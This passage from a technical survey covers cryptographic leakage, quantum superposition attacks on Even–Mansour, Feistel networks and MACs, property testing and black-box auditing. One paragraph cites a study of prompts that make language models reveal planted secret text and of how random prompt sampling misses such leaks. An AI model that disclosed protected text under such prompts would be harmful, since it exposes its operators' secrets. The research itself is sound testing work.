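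Deprez and colleagues combine the two approaches. They take the first ten of AES's eleven clock cycles from a real encryption under a random key, so they need the theorem only for the last cycle, which handles the public ciphertext. They redesigned the circuit so that this cycle leaks roughly a quarter as much information about the key as a middle round does, but the new circuit needs 150% more chip area.

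The theorem proves that a simulator exists but gives no method for building one, and it assumes that the exact distribution of the leakage is known. It also does not rule out leakage about future computations. The models have produced a useful design rule, limiting the number of plaintexts per key, but trusting any particular chip still requires measuring it.

### Identifying a function by measuring the box

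An examiner can use the same attacks to find out what a black box contains. If AES is as secure as cryptographers believe, an examiner can't distinguish it from a random permutation from its answers alone with any feasible number of queries. With a power probe, the examiner can assume that the box runs AES, extract a key and use it to predict the answer to a new input. A random permutation would match the prediction with probability 2^(-128). If the prediction is correct, the examiner can use the key to compute the cipher's answer to any other input. At 100 traces per second, collecting the 2,755 traces used in the contest attack would take less than half a minute.

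If the attack finds no key, the examiner learns much less, because the box may contain a different function or AES with better protection. An examiner who can reach the box only over a network cannot measure its power consumption and has to rely on the answers and the time they take to arrive.

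## Answering queries made in quantum superposition

The distinguishing game has so far assumed that each query is a single input. Zhandry, in *How to Construct Quantum Random Functions*, calls a function standard-secure if a quantum computer limited to such queries can't tell it from a random function. The function is quantum-secure if this remains true when the quantum computer can query many inputs at once in superposition.

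The first threat is moderate. Grover's algorithm finds one key among M candidates with about √M evaluations, so searching the keys of AES-128 takes about 2^64 evaluations instead of 2^127. *Quantum Attacks without Superposition Queries* (Bonnetain, Hosoyamada and colleagues, 2020) puts the whole search at about 2^84 quantum operations. Doubling the key length restores the original margin against this search. However, a few hundred superposition queries can break some designs, regardless of key length.

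### Finding a hidden period

A register of n quantum bits can hold a superposition, which is a weighted combination of all 2^n n-bit strings. The weights are called amplitudes and can be negative. Measuring the register produces one string, with probability equal to its squared amplitude, and destroys the superposition. If an attacker sends a superposition of inputs x, the oracle returns a superposition of pairs (x, F(x)). Measuring it immediately gives one random input and its answer, which is no better than an ordinary query. To do better, the attacker has to make unwanted amplitudes cancel before measuring.

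Simon's algorithm does this for a function f with a hidden period s, meaning that f(x) = f(x XOR s) for every x. Suppose first that f has no other repeated values. In the steps below, y·s is the XOR of the bits of s at the positions where y has a 1.

1. Prepare an equal superposition of all n-bit inputs.
2. Query f once, which gives a superposition of all pairs (x, f(x)).
3. Measure the answer. The input register now holds only the two inputs that produce this answer, z and z XOR s.
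4. Apply a Hadamard transform, which turns each string z into a combination of all strings y, with a minus sign wherever y·z = 1. If y·s = 0, the contributions of the two inputs to y have the same sign and add up. If y·s = 1, they have opposite signs and cancel.
5. Measure the register. The result is a random y with y·s = 0.

Each run gives one linear equation in the bits of s, and after n − 1 independent equations the attacker can solve for s. With n + 20 runs, the chance of failure is at most about one in a million. An attacker limited to ordinary queries has to find two inputs with the same answer, which takes about 2^(n/2) queries. For n = 128, that is about 2^64 queries, compared with 148 for the attacker who can query in superposition.

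### Breaking the Even–Mansour cipher

The Even–Mansour cipher is one of the simplest block ciphers. It uses a public permutation P and two secret n-bit keys:

E(x) = P(x XOR k1) XOR k2

If P is a random permutation on n-bit blocks, an attacker with an ordinary computer needs q_E queries to the cipher and q_P evaluations of P, where q_E·q_P is about 2^n. With 128-bit blocks, the attacker could make 2^64 of each.

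Kuwakado and Morii showed in 2012 that superposition queries break the cipher. Since P is public, the attacker can compute f(x) = E(x) XOR P(x), which equals P(x XOR k1) XOR P(x) XOR k2. Replacing x with x XOR k1 only swaps the first two terms, so f has period k1.

Köhler, Murauer and colleagues (2026), in *Simon's Algorithm for the Even-Mansour Cipher on Quantum Hardware*, ran the attack on a three-bit cipher with k1 = 010 and k2 = 110:

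| x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(x) | 101 | 010 | 011 | 110 | 111 | 100 | 000 | 001 |
| E(x) | 101 | 000 | 011 | 100 | 110 | 111 | 001 | 010 |
| f(x) | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |

If the attacker measures the answer 010, the input register then holds a superposition of 001 and 011. The Hadamard transform cancels every string with a 1 in the middle, leaving 000, 001, 100 and 101. If two runs give 001 and 100, the attacker learns that the last and first bits of k1 are 0. Since k1 is not zero here, it must be 010. One ordinary query then gives k2 = E(000) XOR P(010) = 101 XOR 011 = 110.

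On an IBM quantum processor, about 82% of 100,000 runs produced one of the four correct strings, compared with 50% for noise. The attack also worked for four bits. For five bits, the program that designs the quantum circuit used up the machine's 3.9 terabytes of memory. The experiment demonstrates the algorithm but doesn't threaten real ciphers, because the researchers built the key into the oracle themselves.

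At realistic sizes, f also has accidental repeats unrelated to k1. Kaplan, Leurent and colleagues (2016) proved in *Breaking Symmetric Cryptosystems using Quantum Period Finding* that Simon's algorithm still works unless some other difference t satisfies f(x) = f(x XOR t) for a large fraction of inputs. If that fraction is at most one half for every such t, 3n queries are enough to find a 128-bit k1 with a failure probability below one in a billion.

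### Three Feistel rounds and authentication codes

Kuwakado and Morii had already used Simon's algorithm in 2010 to distinguish three Feistel rounds from a random permutation. As before, the input is (L, R), and the rounds compute X = L XOR f1(R), Y = R XOR f2(X) and Z = X XOR f3(Y). The attacker picks two constants a0 and a1, sets R = a_b for a bit b, and considers the function

g(b, L) = Y XOR a_b = f2(L XOR f1(a_b))

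Flipping b and XORing L with f1(a0) XOR f1(a1) leaves the input to f2 unchanged, so g has a hidden period of n + 1 bits. A random permutation almost certainly has no such period. For 128-bit blocks, the attack takes a few hundred superposition queries, compared with about 2^32 ordinary forward queries.

The oracle returns Z along with Y, and Z could prevent the cancellation because it differs between the two inputs. To avoid this, the attacker can put an equal superposition of all strings in the register that receives Z. XORing Z into that superposition only rearranges its strings, so the register's state does not change.

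Kuwakado and Morii assumed that the round functions were permutations. Kaplan and colleagues extended the attack to random functions, as did Santoli and Schaffner (2016) in *Using Simon's Algorithm to Attack Symmetric-Key Cryptographic Primitives*. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Classical and Quantum Full Plaintext Recovery for Low-Round Feistel-Type Designs* that attacks that distinguish such networks can be adapted to recover whole plaintexts with essentially the same number of queries.

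Kaplan and colleagues found the same kind of period in widely used authentication codes. One version of CBC-MAC computes the tag of a two-block message (m1, m2) as E_k'(E_k(m2 XOR E_k(m1))). If the attacker sets m1 to a0 or a1 and varies m2, Simon's algorithm reveals d = E_k(a0) XOR E_k(a1). A valid tag for (a0, m) is then also valid for (a1, m XOR d).

The usual definition of a forgery, a valid tag on a message the attacker never queried, doesn't work when one query can include every message. Boneh and Zhandry instead call a code broken if an attacker can produce q + 1 valid message–tag pairs after q queries. The CBC-MAC attack meets this definition. If finding d takes q' queries, the attacker can request q' + 1 more tags and use each tag for two messages, which gives 2q' + 2 valid pairs from 2q' + 1 queries.

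A fresh nonce for each message does not stop the attack on GMAC, the authentication part of GCM. For the messages (a_b, x), leaving out a term for the message length, the tag is

a_b·H² XOR x·H XOR (a mask that depends on the nonce)

where H is secret and the multiplication takes place in a finite field. The mask changes with every query, but the period (a0 XOR a1)·H does not. Simon's algorithm uses only one query per run, so it can combine equations from runs with different nonces. The attacker then divides by a0 XOR a1 to get H.

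Encryption in counter mode remains secure, because the cipher receives only counter values even if the attacker submits a superposition of messages.

### Why the tree construction survives

A function can be standard-secure without being quantum-secure. Zhandry extends the key of a pseudorandom function F with a secret number a, chosen between N/2 and N. The new function maps x to F_K(x mod a), so its outputs repeat with period a. An attacker making q ordinary queries can detect the period only if two inputs differ by a multiple of a, which happens with probability at most about 2q²/N. For N = 2^128 and 2^40 queries, this bound is about 2^(-47). With superposition queries, a period-finding algorithm related to Simon's recovers a, unless F is insecure against such queries.

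The tree built from a generator has no such period, but the usual proof of its security fails because it relies on lazy sampling. A single superposition query can pass through every node at a level, so replacing the labels one at a time would take exponentially many steps.

Zhandry's proof replaces the labels with a small collection of samples. At a given level, the game draws r pairs, either from the generator or uniformly, and assigns each node one of them at random. Many nodes then share labels, but an attacker who makes q superposition queries can detect this with an advantage of at most 27q³/r. We can make r large enough to keep this advantage small, then replace the r samples one at a time. The tree is therefore quantum-secure as long as the generator is secure against a quantum attacker who sees a single output.

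The concrete bound is weaker for superposition queries. With Zhandry's constants, the attacker's advantage is at most n·√(216·q³·ε), where ε is the bound for the generator. With 128-bit inputs and 2^40 queries, the ordinary bound was 2^(-53) for ε = 2^(-100). To get the same bound against superposition queries, ε would have to be about 2^(-248).

Similar proofs work for the synthesizer construction and for Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen's function based on LWE. Naor and Reingold's function based on Diffie–Hellman is not even standard-secure, because a quantum computer can break it with ordinary queries.

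### Four and more Feistel rounds

Zhandry's *How to Construct Quantum Random Functions* left open whether a Feistel network built from quantum-secure functions is a quantum-secure permutation. In 2019, Hosoyamada and Iwata announced a proof, in *4-Round Luby-Rackoff Construction is a qPRP*, that four rounds withstand about 2^(n/6) forward superposition queries, where n is the length of a half-block. They also gave an attack that uses about 2^(n/3) queries. For 128-bit blocks, that is roughly 1,600 queries for the proof and 2.6 million for the attack.

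Their proof used Zhandry's compressed oracle, a quantum version of lazy sampling that keeps a list of the inputs and answers the attacker has learned something about. In *Mind the Bad Norms*, Bhaumik, Cogliati and colleagues (2024) found that the proof needs information missing from the list, such as which round-function values belong to the same query. Adding more rounds does not solve this problem. Bhaumik and colleagues stress that they found a gap in the proof and not an attack. They restored the bound of 2^(n/6) for attackers who prepare all their queries in advance.

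Four rounds do fail if the attacker can also make inverse queries, as Ito, Hosoyamada and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum Chosen-Ciphertext Attacks Against Feistel Ciphers*, showed. We can see why by extending the three-round attack. The fourth round computes W = Y XOR f4(Z), and the output is (Z, W). The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Encrypt (L, a_b), with b and L in superposition.
2. XOR d = a0 XOR a1 into W, leave Z unchanged, and decrypt the result.
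3. XOR a_b into the right half of the decrypted block, and call the result h(b, L).

Changing W by d changes Y by d, so decryption recovers X' = X XOR f3(Y) XOR f3(Y XOR d) instead of X. The right half of the decrypted block is Y XOR d XOR f2(X'), and since Y = a_b XOR f2(X), we get h(b, L) = d XOR f2(X) XOR f2(X').

Flipping b and XORing f1(a0) XOR f1(a1) into L, as in the three-round attack, leaves X the same and changes Y by d. The change in Y only swaps f3(Y) and f3(Y XOR d), so X' stays the same too. Therefore h has the same period as g, and Simon's algorithm finds it.

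Carolan (2025), in *Compressed Permutation Oracles*, proved that seven rounds are secure against superposition queries in both directions. The main difficulty was extending the compressed oracle to permutations, whose entries are not independent. The bound is on the order of 2^(n/6) queries, again about 1,600 for 128-bit blocks ignoring constants, and Carolan does not think it is tight. The attack covers four rounds, so these two results leave five and six rounds undecided.

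According to *Indistinguishability Lifting for Keyed Oracles, Compressed Ideal Cipher, and More Applications* (2026), Zhandry had already built a quantum-secure permutation by combining a quantum-secure function with a method from format-preserving encryption. Some format-preserving encryption methods stay secure even when an attacker sees the cipher's whole table, and a superposition query cannot reveal more than that.

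### Whether a device would accept such a query

The obvious objection to these attacks is that ordinary devices don't answer queries in superposition. Alagic, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Quantum Security of the Even-Mansour Cipher*, explain that an attacker can evaluate a function in superposition only by running its circuit on a quantum computer. This is always possible for a public permutation, but not for a keyed function, because the attacker doesn't have the key. The honest parties do have it, but they normally run the function on a classical computer, and even on a quantum computer they would have no reason to accept anything but classical inputs.

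This is a good objection for a bank server or a smart card, but a weaker one for future quantum devices. Kaplan and colleagues point out that such a device could measure every incoming query to force it into a single input, but that this takes careful engineering, and attackers have already exploited faulty implementations of quantum key distribution. The objection fails if the attacker receives the keyed function as a scrambled program, as in Sahai and Waters's encryption scheme, because the attacker can then run it in superposition. Some quantum protocols, including proposals for quantum money, also need the honest parties to evaluate a keyed permutation in superposition.

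Simon's algorithm can also help an attacker who has only ordinary queries. Bonnetain and colleagues attack the Even–Mansour cipher this way:

1. Split k1 into its first n/3 bits, u, and its remaining 2n/3 bits, v. Query the cipher on all 2^(n/3) inputs that end in 2n/3 zeros.
2. Use the stored answers to prepare, on the attacker's own quantum computer, several copies of a superposition of all pairs (x, E(x followed by zeros)).
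3. Guess v', and XOR P(x followed by v') into the answers. The result has period u if the guess is right, and almost certainly has no period if it is wrong.
4. Test for a period with Simon's algorithm, then reverse the computation to restore the copies for the next guess.

Grover's algorithm searches the 2^(2n/3) guesses in about 2^(n/3) steps. For 128-bit blocks, the attack needs about 2^43 ordinary queries, or 110 terabytes of data. Ignoring constants, it takes about 2^64 quantum operations and 16,000 quantum bits. Given the same data, an attacker with an ordinary computer would have to evaluate P about 2^85 times.

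*Post-Quantum Security of the Even-Mansour Cipher* proves that no attack of this type can use far fewer queries. An attacker who makes q_E ordinary queries to the cipher and q_P superposition queries to P has an advantage of at most

10·(q_E·√q_P + q_P·√q_E)/2^(n/2)

The proof analyses the attack in stages, each running from one ordinary query to the next. Earlier quantum proofs often simplified the problem by giving the attacker superposition access to everything, but the theorem would be false for such an attacker. The bound becomes useless when both query counts are near 2^(n/3), which is about how many queries the known attack needs. At lower counts the bound is probably too pessimistic. With n = 128, q_E = 2^30 and q_P = 2^40, the bound on the attacker's advantage is about 2%, while the known attacks achieve only about 2^(-18).

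*Post-Quantum Security of Block Cipher Constructions* (2025) proves a similar result for the LRW construction, which gives a block cipher a tweak t by XORing a secret hash of t into both the input and the output. Superposition queries break LRW because XORing the outputs for the same input under two tweaks gives a function of that input whose period is the XOR of the two hashes. Suppose instead that the attacker can make only ordinary queries to the construction, and that the cipher is ideal, with 128-bit keys and blocks. With 2^40 of these queries and 2^64 quantum evaluations of the cipher, the attacker's advantage is at most about 2^(-42).

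A quantum attacker limited to ordinary queries can sometimes achieve more than a square-root speed-up. *Beyond quadratic speedups in quantum attacks on symmetric schemes* (2021) extends the offline method to 2XOR, a technique for lengthening a cipher's key. According to Köhler and colleagues, this gives a speed-up with exponent 2.5, so an attack that takes 2^160 steps classically takes about 2^64. Doubling the key length to resist quantum attacks is therefore not reliable for every design.

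### Adding a second Even–Mansour round

A designer who needs a cipher that can answer superposition queries can add a second round to the Even–Mansour cipher:

E(x) = P2(P1(x XOR k1) XOR k2) XOR k3

*Security of Key-Alternating Ciphers* (2024) proved security for two or more rounds only against attackers who prepare all their queries in advance. *On The Simplest Quantum-Secure Block Cipher* (Alagic, Carolan and colleagues, 2026) proved that two rounds also withstand adaptive superposition queries to the cipher and both permutations, in both directions. Up to constants, the advantage after q queries is at most √(q³/2^n) + q/2^(n/2), which for 128-bit blocks guarantees security up to about 2^43 queries. The best known attack needs about 2^64. It uses Grover's algorithm to guess the last key, k3, then undoes the second permutation, P2, and applies Simon's algorithm to the remaining round.

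One call to a public permutation is not enough, however the designer arranges the keys. Alagic, Carolan and colleagues show that an attacker can distinguish any such cipher on blocks of ordinary size from a random permutation, using a number of superposition queries roughly proportional to the key length, although the attacker may need unlimited computing time. In a two-round cipher, the rounds also have to differ. If they use the same permutation and all three keys are equal, an attack based on Simon's algorithm recovers the key using on the order of n queries.

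A query budget is therefore useful only if the designer specifies what counts as a query. A one-round Even–Mansour cipher with 128-bit blocks withstands about 2^64 queries from an ordinary computer. It withstands about 2^43 ordinary queries from a quantum computer, but only a few hundred if the quantum computer can query it in superposition.

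## Certifying a property of an unknown function with few queries

The distinguishing game compares two ways of choosing a function. Often, though, a querier has one particular function, doesn't know how it was chosen, and wants to find out whether it has some property, such as being linear or ignoring most of its input bits. Checking every input would settle this, but a function on 128-bit inputs has 2^128 of them.

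A property tester gives a weaker answer with far fewer queries. A function is ε-far from having a property if it differs from every function with the property on at least a fraction ε of inputs. A tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the function has the property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if it is ε-far from having it. If the function lacks the property but is not ε-far from having it, the tester may give either answer. The general definition comes from Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron's *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*. The exact value 2/3 is unimportant, because the majority verdict of 250 independent runs is wrong with probability less than one in a million.

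### Linearity

Three answers can prove that a function is not linear, as the matrix example in the first section showed. In each trial of the test, we pick x and y independently and uniformly at random, and reject a function f with one-bit answers if f(x XOR y) differs from f(x) XOR f(y). Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld worked out what we can conclude when a function keeps passing this test.

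A linear function with a one-bit output is the XOR of a fixed set of its input bits, and it passes every trial. If f is ε-far from linear, each trial rejects it with probability at least ε. For ε = 0.01 and inputs of any length, 300 trials take 900 queries and miss an ε-far function with probability at most 0.99^300, or about 5%.

O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short proof due to Bellare and others. We again write the bits 0 and 1 as 1 and −1, so that XOR becomes multiplication, and write F for f in this notation. For each set S of input positions, let χ_S(x) be the product of the bits of x in S. These products are the linear functions. Let c_S be the average of F(x)·χ_S(x) over all x. If f differs from the linear function χ_S on a fraction d_S of inputs, then c_S = 1 − 2d_S.

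For two different sets S and T, the average of χ_S(x)·χ_T(x) is zero, because some bit appears in only one of the products and is 1 and −1 equally often. There are 2^n such products, as many as there are inputs, so F is the sum of all the terms c_S·χ_S. Since F(x)² is always 1, the squares of the c_S add up to 1. The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. A trial passes when F(x)·F(y)·F(x XOR y) is 1 and fails when it is −1. If A is the average of this product, the probability of passing is 1/2 + A/2.
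2. Replace each F by its sum. Since χ_U(x XOR y) = χ_U(x)·χ_U(y), a term with sets S, T and U averages to zero unless all three sets are the same. What remains is A = the sum of all c_S³.
3. Because the squares add up to 1, this sum is at most the largest c_S. If f is ε-far from linear, every c_S is at most 1 − 2ε, so the probability of passing is at most 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)/2 = 1 − ε.

A function that is close to linear can still give a wrong answer at the input we care about, but we can correct for this by querying other inputs. Suppose f agrees with a linear function g on 99% of inputs. To find g(x) at a given x, we pick a random y and compute f(y) XOR f(x XOR y). The inputs y and x XOR y are each uniformly random, so f agrees with g at both with probability at least 98%, and the result is then g(y) XOR g(x XOR y) = g(x). If we repeat this eleven times and take the majority, the answer is wrong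 less than once in 30 million times, even if f(x) itself is wrong. Someone who needs a linear function can therefore use the corrected values instead of f's.

### Dependence on a few input bits

A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its n input bits. Finding out which bits they are takes a number of queries that grows with log n, but a tester doesn't need to know. Bshouty (2019), in *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations*, uses this method:

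1. Divide the input bits at random into a number of blocks proportional to k², so that the relevant bits of a k-junta probably fall into different blocks. Start an empty list of relevant blocks.
2. Take a random input and a copy with every bit outside the listed blocks set to 0. If the answers differ, an unlisted block matters.
3. To find it, query an input halfway between the two, with half of the differing blocks changed. Its answer differs from one of the other two answers, so keep that pair and repeat until the two inputs differ in only one block. Add the block to the list and return to step 2.
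4. Reject if the list grows beyond k blocks, since each contains at least one relevant bit. If many comparisons in a row show no difference, stop searching.
5. Check that each listed block affects the answer through a single bit, and that f agrees with the simplified function that uses only those bits.

For k = 10 and 1,000 blocks, each binary search takes about ten queries, so the tester can use about 110 queries, plus those for the comparisons, to find the eleven blocks it needs to reject. The number of queries would be no higher for a function with a billion input bits than for one with a thousand.

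Eric Blais's tester needs on the order of k log k + k/ε queries. *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences* (Sağlam, 2018) proved that the k log k term is unavoidable. A tester that fixes all its queries in advance cannot do a binary search and needs about k^(3/2)/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, according to *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* (Chen, Servedio and colleagues, 2017).

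In *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold*, Bshouty and Haddad (2026) reduced the number of queries for small ε to the order of k·2^k + 1/ε. For k = 10 and ε = 10^(-6), that is about one million instead of ten million, ignoring constants. The saving comes from the last check, which compares two functions on about 1/ε inputs and needs the relevant bits of each input. Bshouty and Haddad pick only about log2(1/ε) inputs at random, here about 20, and use all their XORs as the other inputs. The relevant bits of an XOR are the XOR of the relevant bits, so the tester only has to work them out for the first 20.

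These testers may reject a function that differs from a junta on only a few inputs. A tester that accepts every function within ε1 of a k-junta and rejects every function ε2-far from one would often be more useful. But *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (Chen and Patel, 2023) proves that no tester can do this with a number of queries polynomial in k and 1/(ε2 − ε1).

A learner that cannot choose its inputs has a much harder task. With random examples, the obvious method is to try every set of k positions, and for k = 20 and a million input bits there are more than 2^337 sets. With chosen queries, the learner could find each relevant bit by binary search and then fill in a table of about a million answers. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) shows that trying every set is close to the best possible if the learner must succeed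 under every input distribution, assuming no algorithm breaks LWE in time subexponential in the length of the secret. Under these conditions, no learner can learn juntas on log n of n bits in time n^(o(log n/(log log n)²)), while trying every set takes n^(O(log n)).

### Rare exceptions

Confirming with certainty that a function on N inputs returns 0 everywhere takes N queries, because after N − 1 zeros the last input could still return 1. Accepting some risk of error helps little. If the function returns 1 only at one random position, every query returns 0 until one hits that position. Choosing queries based on earlier answers therefore doesn't help, and q queries find the 1 with probability at most q/N. A 95% chance of finding it requires querying 95% of the inputs.

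*Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a set of queried positions whose values determine whether the function has the property. For example, one position that returns 1 certifies that the function is not zero everywhere, but certifying that it is zero everywhere requires querying all N positions.

Bogdanov and Rosen construct a pseudorandom function that is never one-to-one. They pick a secret nonzero n-bit input a and change the function's value there to F_K(0), so that a and 0 have the same output. An algorithm that makes q queries discovers this with probability at most about q/2^n. If the outputs are about three times as long as the inputs, a random function is almost certainly one-to-one, so a pseudorandom function can lack a property that nearly all random functions have.

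Certifying a property can be hard even with access to the code. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies whether any prompt up to a given length makes a language model reveal protected text. Anyone can check a leaking prompt by running the model, but certifying that no prompt leaks is in general co-NP-complete, even with a full description of a deterministic model, meaning it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Feng and Stiller also planted secrets in models and recorded the answers to all 4,096 prompts in a small set. For 30 combinations of model and secret that leaked, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in an expected 41% of cases. If only one of the 4,096 prompts leaked, the sample would miss it 94% of the time.

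If exceptions are more common, random sampling finds them. When a fraction ε of inputs fail, s independent random samples all pass with probability (1 − ε)^s, which is at most e^(−εs). To keep this below η, it is enough to take

s = ln(1/η)/ε

samples. For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3.

| Failure rate ε | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99.9999% confidence | Time for 95% at 1,000 queries a second |
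|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(-2) | 300 | 1,400 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10^(-4) | 30,000 | 140,000 | 30 seconds |
| 2^(-40) | 3.3 trillion | 15 trillion | 104 years |

Reducing the risk of a miss from one in 20 to one in a million takes less than five times as many samples, whereas ruling out a failure rate 100 times lower takes 100 times as many. Having 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were ε or more, a sample of this size would have shown a failure at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular function's failure rate is below ε, which would also depend on how likely such functions were to begin with.

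### The distribution of inputs

A function that passes 300 linearity trials probably agrees with some linear function on at least 99% of inputs, but this percentage counts all inputs equally. Suppose a function on 128-bit inputs is wrong exactly when the input begins with 40 zeros. Its failure rate on uniformly random inputs is 2^(-40), so no feasible sample is likely to show a failure. But a program that uses the function only on whole numbers below 2^88, written in binary with leading zeros, gets a wrong answer every time.

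The remedy is to sample from the distribution of inputs that the function will receive in use. The figures in the table hold for any distribution, as long as the samples are independent and the failure rate is defined over the same distribution. Tests with related queries are harder to adapt. If each input bit is 1 with probability 0.1, each bit of x XOR y is 1 with probability 0.18, so the third query of a linearity trial no longer comes from the same distribution as the first two. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies tests that choose their queries differently to deal with this.

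Sometimes the distribution is unknown, and the tester can only draw samples from it and query the function on inputs it chooses. Juntas need few extra queries in this setting, since *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) gives a tester that uses only about k/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Other properties, such as monotonicity, need many more. A function is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) notes that testing monotonicity takes a number of queries polynomial in n under the uniform distribution, but exponential in n under an unknown one.

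### Small circuits

For some properties, the answers to a few queries contain enough information, but no efficient algorithm can use it. One such property is having a circuit with at most s gates. A tester with unlimited time can collect random examples and accept if some circuit of that size fits them all.

The number of examples the tester needs depends on the number of circuits. A gate with two inputs has one of 16 types and takes each input from one of at most s + n places, so there are at most (16·(s + n)²)^s circuits. For n = 128 and s = 2^16, roughly the size of a circuit for AES, that is about 2^2,360,000. If the function is 0.1-far from all of them, a given circuit fits m random examples with probability at most 0.9^m. With 16 million examples, the chance that any circuit fits them all is therefore very small. Collecting the examples at 1,000 queries a second takes about four and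 a half hours, but the tester then has to search through all the circuits.

Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues made the number of queries independent of n (*Testing for Concise Representations*, 2007). They divide the input bits into blocks, as in the junta test, so the tester never has to identify the relevant bits. Bshouty later reduced the number of queries to about s²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The final search in the original method uses no queries but takes time exponential in s (Servedio, *Testing by implicit learning*, 2010).

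If pseudorandom functions exist, no tester for small circuits can be efficient, because an efficient one could be used as a distinguisher. Suppose every function in a pseudorandom family has a one-bit output and a circuit with at most s gates, where s is polynomial in n. The distinguisher runs the tester on its oracle with ε = 0.1 and outputs 1 if the tester accepts.

In the real world, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3. In the random world, the probability that the function agrees with a given circuit on at least 90% of the N = 2^n inputs equals the probability that N fair coin tosses give at least 90% heads, which is at most 2^(−0.53N). For n = 128, 0.53N is about 10^38, so multiplying by the 2^2,360,000 possible circuits barely changes the bound. A random function is therefore almost certainly 0.1-far from every small circuit, and the tester accepts it with probability at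 most slightly above 1/3. The distinguisher's advantage is at least about 1/3, which contradicts the function's pseudorandomness.

*The Hardest Explicit Construction* (2021) describes the search for small circuits as a universal test for randomness. The tree construction turns any generator into a function with small circuits, so an efficient test for small circuits would break every generator, including those that pass all the standard statistical tests.

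*Efficient Testing Implies Structured Symmetry* (2025) characterises the properties that an efficient tester can check from a small random sample. They depend only on the function's average values on the parts of some easily computed partition of the inputs. For example, a tester can check whether a function returns 1 on at most about 1% of the inputs that begin with 0. It cannot check linearity from such a sample, because a random linear function gives independent random answers until the inputs become linearly dependent, which typically takes about n inputs. The linearity test avoids this problem by choosing its third input.

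The same gap between information and computation appears when a verifier receives samples from an unknown source and decides whether they follow a known distribution. For n-bit strings, this can take about 2^(n/2) samples if the source is unrestricted. Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States*, assume instead that an efficient algorithm produces the samples, possibly with correlations between them. A verifier with unlimited time then needs only polynomially many samples. Efficient verifiers exist for all efficiently samplable distributions if and only if one-way functions do not exist. If one-way functions do exist, a dishonest source can fool an efficient verifier by running the correct sampling algorithm with the output of a pseudorandom generator in place of random bits.

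## Auditing a system only through its inputs and outputs

An auditor who can only query a system and then pass or fail it acts as a distinguisher. Suppose we draw a system from either an acceptable kind or an unacceptable kind, and every efficient querier has an advantage of at most ε in telling them apart. If an efficient audit passes acceptable systems 95% of the time, it passes unacceptable ones with probability at least 95% − ε. A stricter audit does not help, because it fails acceptable systems almost as often as unacceptable ones.

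No efficient black-box audit can separate an acceptable system from an unacceptable one if the two look alike to every efficient querier. An audit can still catch a system that misbehaves on a noticeable share of inputs, because random queries would soon reveal a failure.

### A lottery with a secret key

Suppose a lottery draws six numbers out of 49, which gives 13,983,816 possible results. For draw number t, the lottery's computer evaluates a pseudorandom function F_K(t) with 128-bit outputs, takes the remainder after dividing by 13,983,816, and looks up the corresponding result in a public list. Taking the remainder makes some results slightly more likely than others, but this adds at most about 2^(-104) to anyone's advantage.

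Two draws a week for twenty years produce 2,080 results. An auditor who has all of them cannot distinguish them from the results of a fair machine with numbered balls, but anyone who holds K can compute next week's result and buy the winning ticket.

An auditor with unlimited time could find K by exhaustive search. Even that auditor would fail if an insider had tossed coins for all 2,080 results in advance and kept the list, because the results would then be truly random. The list takes about six kilobytes, compared with 16 bytes for the key. In both cases, the lottery is unfair because somebody knows the results before the draw, and the results contain no evidence of that.

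### Committed seeds, public randomness and verifiable random functions

Since the results cannot show that a draw was fair, the lottery has to use a procedure that outsiders can check. A simple one uses a commitment, a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026), a commitment must be hiding, so that it leaks nothing about the secret, and binding, so that nobody can later open it to a different secret. The lottery commits to K before selling tickets and reveals K at the end of the year, so that anyone can then recompute every draw.

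Committing to a key exposes an operator who later changes a result, but the operator still knows all the results in advance. The operator can also try keys before committing to one, and needs about 14 million attempts to find a key that gives a chosen result in a chosen draw.

Several parties can generate the seed together. After ticket sales close, each party commits to a random string, and once all have committed, they reveal the strings and XOR them. If at least one party chose its string at random and kept it secret until the others had committed, nobody could have predicted or steered the result. However, the last party to reveal can work out the result first and refuse to continue if it is unfavourable, so the rules must include a procedure for that case.

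Public randomness avoids this problem by using a value from outside the lottery. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) mentions the League of Entropy, whose beacon publishes a new random string at regular intervals. The lottery announces in advance which future string it will use and how it will turn that string into a result. Couteau and colleagues want to use public values to choose test data for AI models. They suggest lottery draws as one source, because anyone who could steer a lottery would normally do so for money.

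Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced verifiable random functions in 1999. A verifiable random function is a pseudorandom function whose key holder can prove that an answer is correct without revealing the secret key. The key holder publishes a public key and returns each answer with a proof that anyone can check. Only one answer per input has a valid proof, and an answer still looks random to anyone who has not seen its proof.

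A common construction uses the same kind of group as Naor and Reingold's function. The secret key is a number k and the public key is g^k. To answer x, the key holder hashes x to a group element h and computes h^k. The proof shows that h^k and g^k have the same exponent, without revealing k.

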